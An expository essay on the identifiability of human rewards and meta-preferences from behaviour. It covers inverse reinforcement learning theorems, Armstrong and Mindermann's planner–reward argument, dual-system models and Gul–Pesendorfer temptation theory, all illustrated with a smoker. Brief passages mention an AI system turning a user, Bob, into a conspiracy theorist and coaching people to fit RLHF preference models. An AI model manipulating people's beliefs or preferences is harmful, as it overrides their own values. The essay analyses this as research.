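Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain the ambiguity by counting in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They use this second model, with rewards that depend on the state and the act but not on where the act leads. With n states and k acts there are n × k rewards to find, but the observer has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the acts in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of being in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose these values freely,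 and that for each choice exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour. Some reward function therefore fits any behaviour in which every act has a positive probability, so an observer who watches a person in one environment can never discover that the person lacks a single reward function.

The ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) shows that all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour rank every possible way of behaving in that environment in the same order. Those that fit an optimal agent's behaviour agree on the best way of behaving, though usually not on how to rank the rest.

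The guarantee fails if the environment or the discount factor changes. When someone sells the woman a box containing only nuts, it matters whether she values them at 2 or at 6. When the man becomes impatient, with γ = 0.5, his original rewards make the café route worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so he goes straight home, but the shaped rewards make it worth 11 − 0.5 × 6 = 8, so he stops for coffee. Skalse measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviour alike, to 1. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the distance between two reward functions that fit the same earlier behaviour can be arbitrarily close to 1. The same happens if the discount factor changes at all, provided the person's actions affect where she goes. These are worst cases, and a learner with sensible prior assumptions might avoid them, but more data from the old environment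 would not help.

### One scale or several

Positive scaling is the only change in the list that is still harmless when the environment changes, and only if all the rewards are scaled by the same factor. Suppose the smoker craves on four days a week and is free on three, whatever she does, and an assistant must decide whether to keep cigarettes in her house for the whole week. Having them there is worth 1 to her on a craving day and −b on a free day, when she throws them out if she can, with b positive. If the assistant adds up the week, keeping them is worth 4 − 3b. With b = 1 the total is 1 and the assistant keeps them, and with b = 2 it is −2 and the assistant removes them. A perfect chooser behaves the same on her free days for every positive b, so the assistant can't learn the size of b by watching her on those days.

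IRL theorems avoid this problem by assumption. We can describe the smoker as a Markov decision process if we make craving part of the state, so that one reward function covers both kinds of day. But then, while she craves, she must weigh the rewards of a free day exactly as she will when it comes, apart from discounting. This means that the weights w and w′ introduced earlier must multiply to 1. (Once we scale R₀ so that both weights are 1, the standing values she gives to the other state on the two kinds of day must also be equal and opposite.) If the product is 0.2, she has no single reward function, and the theorems don't apply to her.

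### Adding a second environment

The café suggests a way to rule out potential shaping. If the man becomes impatient and keeps the same rewards, his new route home shows whether the shaped rewards were the real ones. Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about two people who have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Both people must get the bonus for varied behaviour, and the observer must know its size. Write E₁ and E₂ for the average over next states in the two environments. The pair of environments is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

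u₁(s) − γ₁·E₁[u₁(s′)] = u₂(s) − γ₂·E₂[u₂(s′)]

can hold for every state and act only when u₁ or u₂ is the same in all states. In that case, either exactly one reward function fits both people, up to an added constant, or none does. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition more simply. Identification fails if we can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and get the same shaped reward from both.

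Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same behavioural assumption and find an equivalent condition that a computer can check. They build a matrix from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors, with one row for each state-act pair and two columns for each state. The reward function is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations for the two sets of unknown state values, and one unknown always remains because adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 acts, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. If only the discount factor differs, the condition is that a smaller matrix,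 made of the differences between the acts' transition probabilities, has rank |S| − 1.

The two people can be one person at different times. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert adapt to a changing environment while her rewards stay fixed. Cao and colleagues show that one person in one environment can be enough if there is a known last day. On that day she has no future rewards to consider, apart from a final one that the observer must already know. Comparing her choices then with those on earlier days separates what she enjoys now from what she is working towards. The method also requires that she can reach every state by the last day and that her possible plans differ enough in how long they keep her in each state. For the smoker, the final reward would be the value of ending up with or without the craving, which is what the observer wants to find out.

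### Making craving part of the state

Now suppose that the smoker does have a single reward function, with γ = 0.9, and that her choices affect her craving. On a craving day, she has a 10% chance of waking up free if she smokes and a 30% chance if she abstains. On a free day, she has a 50% chance of waking up with the craving if she smokes and a 10% chance if she abstains. The table gives two sets of rewards for her.

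| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking on a craving day | 3 | 3.9 |
| Abstaining on a craving day | 0 | 2.7 |
| Smoking on a free day | 4 | −1.5 |
| Abstaining on a free day | 5 | 3.1 |

Account B is account A after shaping with a potential of 10 for being free and 0 for craving, where the next day's potential is averaged over the states each act may lead to. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, both accounts predict that she smokes on 85% of craving days and abstains on 97% of free ones. In account A she finds abstaining hard but sometimes does it anyway because she may wake up free. In account B she doesn't much mind abstaining. A free day without a cigarette is better than a craving day with one in account A (5 against 3) but worse in account B (3.1 against 3.9). If a clinic offered, once, to make sure she woke up free the next morning, she would accept on account A, because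 waking up free is worth about 7 more than waking up craving, and refuse on account B, because it is worth about 3 less.

Choices made under a second discount factor would settle the matter. With only two states, Rolland and colleagues' condition is met if at least one act changes the chance of craving the next day, and abstaining does. But the observer would need a smoker with the same rewards and a different, known degree of patience, who would probably be hard to find.

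Most ordinary changes of environment do not help the observer tell accounts A and B apart. Suppose a tobacconist opens round the corner, or the smoker takes a job with a longer commute. If her craving responds to her acts as it did before, and γ is the same, a potential that depends only on craving adds the same amounts to her rewards before and after the change. Both accounts can then fit her old life and her new one, and by the condition of Cao and colleagues, no number of such changes can distinguish them. The observer needs a change in how the craving itself comes and goes, such as a medicine that makes relapse less likely. Even then, her rewards must stay the same, and a medicine that prevents relapse might also make smoking less enjoyable.

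Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues also assume that rewards depend on the current state and action but not on the next state, which matters more for meta-preferences than for most things. Take a third account, in which the smoker has all the rewards of account A, plus 9 whenever she wakes up free, minus 10 for every day she is free. This change is pure potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the best behaviour unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. The third account therefore agrees with A about the clinic and about any medicine. This is the same ambiguity as the arbitrary zero point of the free state, since we can always move value between becoming free and being free. Excluding rewards for arriving in a state may be reasonable for a robot moving around a grid, but relief at having lost a craving is such a reward, so excluding it decides part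 of the question in advance.

### When the craving is like the weather

If the smoker's craving comes and goes regardless of what she does, observing her in a second environment won't identify her reward, because a bonus for every craving-free day adds the same amount to the value of everything she could do. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of experts when the state contains an exogenous variable, one whose changes depend only on its own previous value. This holds even if the variable behaves differently for different experts.

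They tested this in a grid of 100 squares with wind from one of four directions, which pushes the agent one extra square. Each additional expert, up to four, narrowed the set of possible rewards, and further experts added nothing. Yet any of the remaining reward functions could train an agent to behave optimally under new patterns of wind. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward function learned from two experts can train an optimal agent in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

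If nobody can influence the smoker's craving, a learner can predict what she will buy in another town, with another pattern of cravings, without knowing what a free day is worth to her. If an assistant can book her a treatment, her craving does respond to a choice, and her decision about the treatment would reveal something new. The condition therefore fails in the one case where the value of a free day matters.

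Knowing in advance what a reward is made of can also help. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies outside its control, the matrix of Rolland and colleagues has rank 552, but identification needs 799. When they assume that the firm cares only about sales, its remaining capital and the cost of investment, the weights on all three are identified exactly. None of these depends on productivity alone. A standing value for freedom depends on the craving alone, so adding it to a list of what the smoker cares about brings the ambiguity back, and leaving it off means assuming that m is 0.

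### Impatience that changes with time

All the theorems so far assume exponential discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. People seem to discount more steeply over short delays than long ones, and many psychologists and economists model this with a hyperbolic function, 1/(1 + kt) for a delay of t. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to a man who hasn't joined yet, so he wants to join and exercise. Once he has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and he would rather go home.

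Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways he might act. If he is resolute, he sticks to his original plan and exercises. If he is naïve, he joins and then goes home. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he would go home, so he never joins. An observer who sees him walk past the gym therefore can't tell whether he dislikes exercise or wants to exercise but expects that he wouldn't follow through.

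They add Boltzmann noise to each type, and assume that the observer knows the type, the discount function and β, and that every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Behaviour then identifies the reward function of naïve and sophisticated people up to a form of potential shaping that is adapted to the discount function and has no simple formula. They leave open the exact ambiguity for resolute people and which type real people resemble.

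The remaining ambiguity is a problem for an assistant meant to help the man follow the plan he would make if he discounted exponentially. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three types, some reward functions that fit his behaviour lead to different optimal plans under exponential discounting. This happens in every episodic environment where his acts affect which state comes next, unless the exponential discount factor γ equals the weight he puts on a reward one step away relative to an immediate one. In the gym example that ratio is 0.5, so watching him for any length of time would not show a learner what he would do with γ = 0.9.

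### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone new to films may watch many bad ones before discovering that she likes thrillers. A predictor that treats her early choices as evidence of settled taste will misjudge her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that sees only the choices of a person who is still learning. What the predictor can infer depends on how she learns.

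In their first model the person is a no-regret learner, meaning her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The predictor can do as well as she does, apart from a small constant, by assuming that her last choice is best, but it can't do much more. If she watches a thriller every night, thrillers may be worth 1 to her and everything else 0, or she may like all genres equally. She is a perfect no-regret learner in both cases, so the predictor's error about her full reward function may never shrink.

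In the second model she makes Boltzmann-noisy choices based on an estimate of her rewards, and the estimate converges to the truth. The predictor can then infer her rewards from how often she chooses each genre. Suppose β is 1 and over the years she picks thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%. Each genre is chosen about e times as often as the next, so its reward is about 1 higher. If the rewards add up to zero, they are about 1, 0 and −1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero, although the bound is weak for options she rarely takes. The proof requires that β is known, that her reward function stays fixed while she learns about it, and that the noise persists after she has learned. They admit this is an odd picture of human limits, since the person eventually estimates her rewards perfectly but still makes mistakes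 when choosing.

The predictor never sees her estimate, so the same record could come from someone who was never wrong about anything but whose tastes changed. Hayashi's music lover, who sets out to acquire a taste for complex music, might go to increasingly difficult concerts, just as someone might who had always liked such music but was slow to notice. With enough data, the method reports the tastes she ends up with. It would do the same for Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, and treat his new reading habits as showing what he had always wanted.

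## When the person may be irrational

The theorems about varied environments all assume that the observer knows the rule that turns a person's rewards into her choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn if he had to infer both the rule and the rewards.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes R and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so a lack of data can't be what prevents him from identifying R.

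Every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because the planner p could ignore its input and always return π. Nobody thinks that people choose that way, but less artificial pairs of planner and reward function cause the same problem. Suppose the smoker smokes on every craving day and abstains on every free day. The table gives four accounts of her behaviour.

| Account | How she chooses (p) | What she wants (R) | What an assistant that maximised R would do |
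|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the act with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
| Anti-rational | Takes the act with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Keep cigarettes from her on craving days and press them on her on free days |
| Indifferent | Smokes when craving and abstains when free, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
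| Tempted | Takes the act with the highest reward, except that she smokes whenever she craves | 1 for abstaining, 0 for smoking | Keep cigarettes from her |

All four accounts predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the rational, anti-rational and indifferent ones degenerate because one can construct them mechanically from any policy. But the rational account isn't obviously silly in her case, since it gives her the rewards assumed in the calculations about the pill.

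Watching her in a second environment would not help, because each account already covers what she does in every situation, including a town where cigarettes cost twice as much.

Hedging doesn't solve the assistant's problem either. Suppose that on one account giving her a cigarette is worth 1 and withholding it is worth −1, and that on the opposite account the numbers are reversed. An assistant that tosses a coin gets 0 on average on both accounts, which is 1 less than the best it could have done and half the largest possible shortfall of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

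### Why simplicity does not decide

Many silly theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually reject them by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Applying p to R in any compatible pair gives the policy. If the instruction to do so takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can have a program shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction would produce a shorter program for the policy. We can build the rational pair from the policy by adding instructions to reward whatever the policy recommends and to choose the act with the highest reward. If these also take 100 bits, the rational pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, which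 is within 200 bits of the minimum. Similar additions give the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. The exact figures don't matter as long as the programming language can express the additions briefly, as ordinary languages can.

Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of both halves of the tempted account, the smoker wants to smoke every day, and on free days she does what she wants least. She buys the same packs because the two minus signs cancel, and the signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

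Even a tiny difference in length could matter to a learner that halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. A 20-bit difference would make it favour the shorter explanation by about a million to one. But its choice would then depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could even invent a language in which the whole program for the right pair is "0".

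They also conjecture that the pair most of us would call reasonable is a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain more information. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A pair that treats this anchoring effect as a bias has to specify how large it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that their participants differed over the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever judged it reasonable as well as about the person who made the choices.

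This is the weakest step. The smoker's behaviour comes from a brain and is also very complicated, so a complicated pair could be part of the shortest program that generates it. If her brain computes rewards and then fails to act on them, that may be the shortest way to describe it. The learner would still need a way to rule out the same pair with its signs reversed.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. One could require p and R to be about equally complex, which excludes the three degenerate pairs in the table. But this would still allow a pair that describes a smoker as perfectly rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends.

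### Whether the craving is a bias

If we don't know the planner, we can't even be sure that the smoker prefers a cigarette to none on a craving day. "She wants to smoke" and "she wants to quit, but the craving makes her smoke" predict the same purchases and differ only in whether the craving is part of R or p.

Anchoring raises the same question. Armstrong (2020) observes in *Learning human preferences* that it is formally very close to a taste. One shopper pays more for chocolate because she has just thought of a high number, and another pays more because she is hungry. In both cases the price depends on a circumstance that has nothing to do with the chocolate, yet most of us would call only the number's effect a bias. Armstrong also notes that we can describe hunger either as a preference for eating that comes and goes or as a permanent preference for eating when hungry. The same is true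 of a craving for cigarettes.

What separates the number from the hunger is that the shopper would be embarrassed to learn that a number had affected her, and wouldn't mind hearing the same of her hunger. She has a meta-preference about what should influence her choices. So a programmer who puts the craving into p has already assumed that the smoker disowns it, and one who puts it into R has assumed that she doesn't. For Frankfurt's unwilling addict the craving belongs in p, and for the willing addict it belongs in R. (Some mistakes are easier to classify. If she buys a pack because she misread the price, we hardly need her views on misreading.)

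### What a planner and a reward leave out

Even the right pair of planner p and reward R cannot represent some meta-preferences. R assigns numbers to states and acts. If we make craving part of the state, as the IRL theorems require, the standing value m becomes an ordinary reward for being free of craving. But the smoker may object less to the craving than to its determining what she does, and that is a preference about p. R cannot express this preference, because two planners that lead her to do the same things in the same states earn the same reward. We could include how she decides in the state, but then the theorem applies to the larger set of states, and her behaviour is compatible with every possible attitude to her own decision-making.

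Armstrong accepts that preferences over preferences don't seem to fit the (p, R) format easily. His example is a religious believer who wants to go on believing. The believer flinches from sceptical arguments, but is sure that his god would protect him from doubt if he examined them. If asked, he says that he doesn't want to doubt his god and that he does want to learn the truth. His flinching could be a bias in how he handles evidence or a means of keeping a faith he values, and he might describe it either way himself, depending on the question. Armstrong adds that people resent a situation more if somebody manipulated them into it, so they care about how they came to want or have something as well as about having it. He doesn't know how much more complicated the format would have to become to represent such preferences.

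The format can at least describe a person whose behaviour an AI system has changed, such as Bob the conspiracy theorist. One account compatible with his behaviour is that Bob is still rational and maximises a reward function that assigns different rewards after the system intervenes. Another is that his rewards have not changed, but he no longer acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's preferences as putting him in a situation where his policy does badly by his reward function R. By this definition, the system has overridden Bob's preferences only if his rewards have not changed. They add that, since there is no natural baseline, an assistant also overrides an irrational person's preferences if it fails to make him fully rational.

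### Learning the bias along with the reward

In practice, researchers choose a kind of bias in advance and infer its strength together with the rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) motivates this with the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. The learner considers a set of possible agents, who may have false beliefs, discount hyperbolically, and make random errors, and who may or may not foresee their own impatience. It then infers which agents best explain a few choices.

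In one example, an agent goes to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. A learner that allows only for random error concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts. The learner built by Evans and colleagues assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, and this probability rises if its prior makes large random errors less likely. People reason in much the same way. After seeing evidence that an agent liked the café, 120 participants rated explanations of a later detour to the doughnut shop, and they rated the explanation that the agent gave in to temptation highest.

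Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models the conflict inside the agent more directly. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. Each has its own reward function, r₁ and r₂. System 2 chooses, but it pays a control cost whenever it departs from what system 1 wants:

value of a = r₂(a) − ψ·(r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

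Here a* is system 1's favourite act and ψ is how hard it is to resist. For a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie, Peysakhovich sets r₁ at 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the kale, and r₂ at −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the kale. With ψ = 3, the doughnut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − 3 = −2, so she eats the doughnut. If she chooses a day ahead, each system discounts its reward. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the doughnut is worth −0.99 and the kale 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81, so she chooses the kale.

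Peysakhovich then simulates such agents on a grid that contains a doughnut and a kale smoothie. An agent that starts far from the doughnut takes a detour around it to reach the kale, and one that starts near the doughnut eats it. Ordinary IRL infers that the agent likes doughnuts, because only a positive reward would explain eating them. A learner that trusted this result would offer the agent a doughnut rather than nothing, although r₂ assigns the doughnut a reward of −1.

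Peysakhovich's adapted method searches for the two reward functions that make the observed paths most likely. It correctly recovers that only system 1 likes doughnuts. But the method is given both discount factors and fifty noisy paths from every starting square. It also requires specifying whether system 1 is naïve or sophisticated about getting its way later. When Peysakhovich fits the naïve version to paths from sophisticated agents, the method makes the same mistake as ordinary IRL. Fitting the sophisticated version to paths from naïve agents still puts the preferences in the right order.

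The assumption that matters most for meta-preferences is that r₂ is the person's true utility. Peysakhovich states this assumption, but his method doesn't test it. It seems plausible for the smoker. But a shy man at a wedding might love to dance and hold back because he thinks dancing is undignified. The same method would find an r₁ that rewards dancing and an r₂ that doesn't, and an assistant that acted on r₂ would help him avoid dancing. He may wish he cared less about his dignity, but the method can't reveal whether he does, because it assumes his meta-preference from the start.

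Since 2025 several groups have fitted such models to more realistic behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues infer biases of attention, and Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate how expert each person is while learning what they all want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most ambitious recent example. It models people who look only a few steps ahead, using records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The model has one reward function and several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps, and it estimates from each situation how much weight to give each planner. On new episodes it correctly predicts the person's next action 65% of the time at the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that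 assumes unlimited foresight.

The better planner hardly changed the inferred reward. The rewards inferred with it correlate with those of the standard method at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway, only slightly less than two training runs of the same method correlate with each other. Better prediction isn't good evidence about rewards in any case, since a system that imitates the participants without any reward function predicts 69% and 79% of their actions. Kim and colleagues also have to rule out potential shaping by assumption. Their model doesn't represent what a driver thinks of her own short-sightedness, which she may regard as a failing or as a sensible way to drive.

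Another response is to change people to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether people can be influenced to express their preferences as an assumed model predicts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and it needs such a model to turn those judgements into rewards. Influencing people in this way may do little harm when they are judging a robot's route, but it is riskier with meta-preferences, since coaching a smoker to answer consistently might change what she wants to want.

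### Looking inside

The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches her decisions might get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above a half. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and calls because it is below a half. Her call fits both explanations, but anyone who could read her algorithm could tell which is right.

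An observer who knew a person's algorithm would still have to know what its parts mean. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong considers Alice playing poker against Bob. One component of her algorithm has an output that depends on how confident Bob looks, so it might estimate the strength of his hand. But if Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, his confidence is a sign of a weak hand, and the same calculation points to the opposite goal. Armstrong suggests watching how the component learns. If it revises its estimate upwards whenever Bob plays confidently and turns out to have good cards, we have reason to think that it estimates the strength of his hand.

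Readers objected that we could tell whether Alice wants Bob or money from her behaviour alone, such as whether she flirts with Bob or what she tells her friends. Armstrong replies in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that an agent could want Bob and still act like a money-lover in every situation. We dismiss this possibility because no human we know is like that, but this relies on assumptions about people that we didn't get from watching Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Since people largely agree on them, for instance that drink impairs judgement, Armstrong describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A system could extract the assumptions people already use and apply them to anyone.

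A critic in the comments denies that this makes anything easier. The critic argues that if we can't identify people's preferences from their behaviour, we can't identify how they infer each other's preferences either, because we would have to infer that from behaviour too. The critic also rejects any AI that acts on what people currently believe about one another's values, since those beliefs may rest on bad information or confused philosophy.

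Armstrong concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but thinks that both are possible. He argues that people build mental models of real and imagined situations, and mark some outcomes within them as better than others. He calls a model together with its mark a proto-preference. Proto-preferences are facts about what goes on in people's heads, so two people who behave identically can have different ones. Meta-preferences are facts of the same kind. When the smoker imagines a day without the craving and marks it as better, she has a meta-preference, even if she never acts on it. This view also makes the craving easy to classify, because Armstrong doesn't count reflexes as embodying values, but does count people's attitudes to them.

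This only moves the difficulty. Armstrong himself says it is a normative assumption that these marks are what the person really wants. Leaving out reflexes is a further choice, and the willing addict might object to it. The critic adds that we would need to know which models are the person's own. When the smoker imagines her mother's delight at her quitting, the model in her head has a favourable mark on it, but the mark is her mother's. The critic doubts that neuroscience will be able to do any of this within ten years, yet calls it the most promising approach to value learning. Armstrong admits that he was "a bit glib" about neuroscience.

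How many assumptions one needs depends on how the brain is organised. In the optimistic scenario of Armstrong's 2020 post, a programmer labels a few examples of biases and preferences, and the learner picks up the distinction well enough to learn what people want from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences share so much machinery that a few examples don't separate them. The learner could then read every psychology paper ever written and treat them only as more human behaviour to predict. Evolution may have produced this kind of overlap, since the moral preference for purity seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A craving looks like a hard case because it draws on ordinary liking and habit.

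If researchers could find the marks in the smoker's brain and measure their strength, they might learn whether she wishes to be free of the craving. To find w, they would also have to compare the strength of her response to a free day when she imagines it while craving and when she is living through it. The comparison works only if equally strong signals mean equal rewards in both states. A craving could strengthen or weaken all her signals, much as it could change how reliably she picks the better option.

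## What choosing one's own future options reveals

People also make menu choices, which determine what they can choose later. A smoker can book a smoke-free hotel room, leave her purse at home or ask a friend to hide the packet. If she books the smoke-free room when a smoking room costs the same, she gives up an option and gets nothing in exchange. Someone who cared only about whether she ended up smoking, and trusted herself to abstain, would be indifferent between the rooms. Her booking is therefore evidence about her preferences that her cigarette purchases don't provide.

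### Restaurants in the morning, dishes at noon

The standard theory of such choices comes from Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*. Their example is a person who isn't hungry in the morning and prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but expects to crave the hamburger at noon. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go to an ordinary one and resist. To cover both cases Gul and Pesendorfer give her two utility functions. The commitment utility u(x) is what dish x is worth to her when she can't have anything else. The temptation utility v(x) measures how strongly the dish pulls at her once she is sitting at the table. A menu A is then worth

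U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the dishes in A. If she eats x, she gets u(x) and pays a cost of self-control, max v(y) − v(x), which is the gap between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one she eats. The best compromise is the dish with the highest u + v.

On a menu with one dish, the two v terms cancel and leave u(x), so her choices between one-dish restaurants reveal u. At the table, max v(y) is the same whichever dish she orders, so it doesn't affect her choice, and her order reveals only u + v.

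Gul and Pesendorfer prove that someone's ranking of menus takes this form if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Three adapt the usual conditions of expected-utility theory to menus. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires her to rank the combination of any two menus somewhere between them. She can't like the combined menu better than both, as she might if she wanted to keep her options open, or worse than both. They use further axioms about temptation to derive the separate claim that she will order by u + v at lunchtime. One of these is that taking a dish off the menu never hurts her if she eats the same thing as before.

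### Two people who order the salad

Anna is on a diet. Ben's doctor wants him to gain weight, but he finds it hard to order anything heavy.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| u of salad, u of burger | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| v of salad, v of burger | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| u + v of salad, u + v of burger | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Worth of a menu with only salad | 3 | 1 |
| Worth of a menu with only burger | 0 | 2 |
| Worth of a menu with both | 1 | 1 |

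Anna and Ben both order the salad when they can have either dish. Allowing for noise in their choices doesn't distinguish them, since under the exponential rule with β = 1 each would order it 73% of the time. But in the morning Anna would choose the salad bar and Ben the burger stand. Anna prefers the ordinary restaurant to the burger stand because she expects to resist the burger there. Ben thinks the ordinary restaurant is no better than the salad bar because he expects to give in and order salad. A learner that had only seen their lunches would order salad for both of them, even though Ben would have given something up to prevent it.

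Anna's u and v become Ben's if we move 2 units of the salad's value from u to v and 2 units of the burger's from v to u. Such transfers never change u + v, so observing more lunches, from menus of any length, puts no limit on what u might be. But a single choice between the salad bar and the burger stand distinguishes Anna from Ben.

### How strong the urge is, and how much she minds

Menu choices can also show the size of v. Suppose Anna can either go to the ordinary restaurant or enter a draw that commits her to the salad with probability p and to the burger otherwise. The draw is worth 3p and the restaurant is worth 1, so she is indifferent when p is one third. She knows she would eat the salad at the restaurant, so refusing the burger there is as bad for her as a two-thirds chance of having to eat it instead of the salad.

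If we vary the tempting dish and repeat the exercise, we can measure v for each dish in units of u. Gul and Pesendorfer show that when a person has some self-control, and her two rankings are neither the same nor exact opposites, u and v are unique apart from their zero points and one scale that they share. Now put a factor k on the cost of self-control:

U(A) = max [u(x) − k·(max v(y) − v(x))]

Anna's choices fit k = 1 with a burger whose pull has strength v = 2, but they fit k = 0.1 with v = 20 or k = 4 with v = 0.5 equally well, because only the product kv affects which menu she picks. She may have a strong craving that she doesn't much mind resisting, or a weak one that bothers her a lot to resist. The same problem arose with w and R₀ in the smoker example. It doesn't matter to an assistant that books restaurants, but an assistant that counted satisfying a craving as good in itself would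 need to know whether the burger's pull was 20 or 0.5.

We can recover the product only because Anna sometimes resists. Gul and Pesendorfer also describe a person who always gives in to temptation. She eats whatever tempts her most, and uses u only to break ties and, in the morning, to judge what she will end up eating. Her menu choices reveal u and v, but each on its own scale, so we can't compare the strength of her urges with anything she values. The same is true of a smoker who has never resisted the urge to smoke.

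Anna may also dislike having the craving, whatever she then eats. If she will have it in every restaurant, this dislike lowers the value of every menu by the same amount, so her choices can't reveal it. Likewise, neither buying a packet nor choosing between hotel rooms reveals m, the standing value the smoker puts on being free of her craving, unless the choice of room affects whether she craves. Frankfurt's doctor, who would like to feel his patients' craving but not to take the drug, would lock the medicine cabinet, and so would an addict who hates the craving. Locking it is therefore evidence about which desire a person wants to win, but little evidence about which desires she wants to have.

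### Which ranking is the better judgement

It is natural to call u Anna's considered view and v the thing that gets in its way. Gul and Pesendorfer go further and hold that her preferences don't change between morning and noon. In their model she is one person who would rather not struggle, and she is clearly better off if the burger disappears. In Robert Strotz's 1955 model, her preferences do change. The morning self restricts what the noon self can choose, and removing an option is never a clear gain because one of the selves loses. Both models predict the same behaviour for someone who always gives in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, add that in finite settings their approach covers everything that time-inconsistent models generate and also allows for self-control. That favours their model as a description, but an assistant still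 can't infer from it whether removing the burger helps Anna as a whole or favours her morning self over her noon self.

The economist Klaus Nehring came closer to Frankfurt in a 2006 working paper, "Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences". Nehring treats self-control as the result of preferences about preferences, so a tempted person cares which preference she acts on as well as what she eats. A much cruder version than Nehring's shows how this could differ from Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Suppose Anna can act on v with no loss of utility, or on u with a fixed loss of 2. The ordinary restaurant is then worth 3 − 2 = 1, as before. Now add a chocolate cake with u = 0 and v = 2.5. She still eats the salad. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula the menu's value falls to 0.5, because its most tempting item is now more tempting, but with a fixed loss it stays at 1. Enough observations of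 her choices between menus could show which model describes her.

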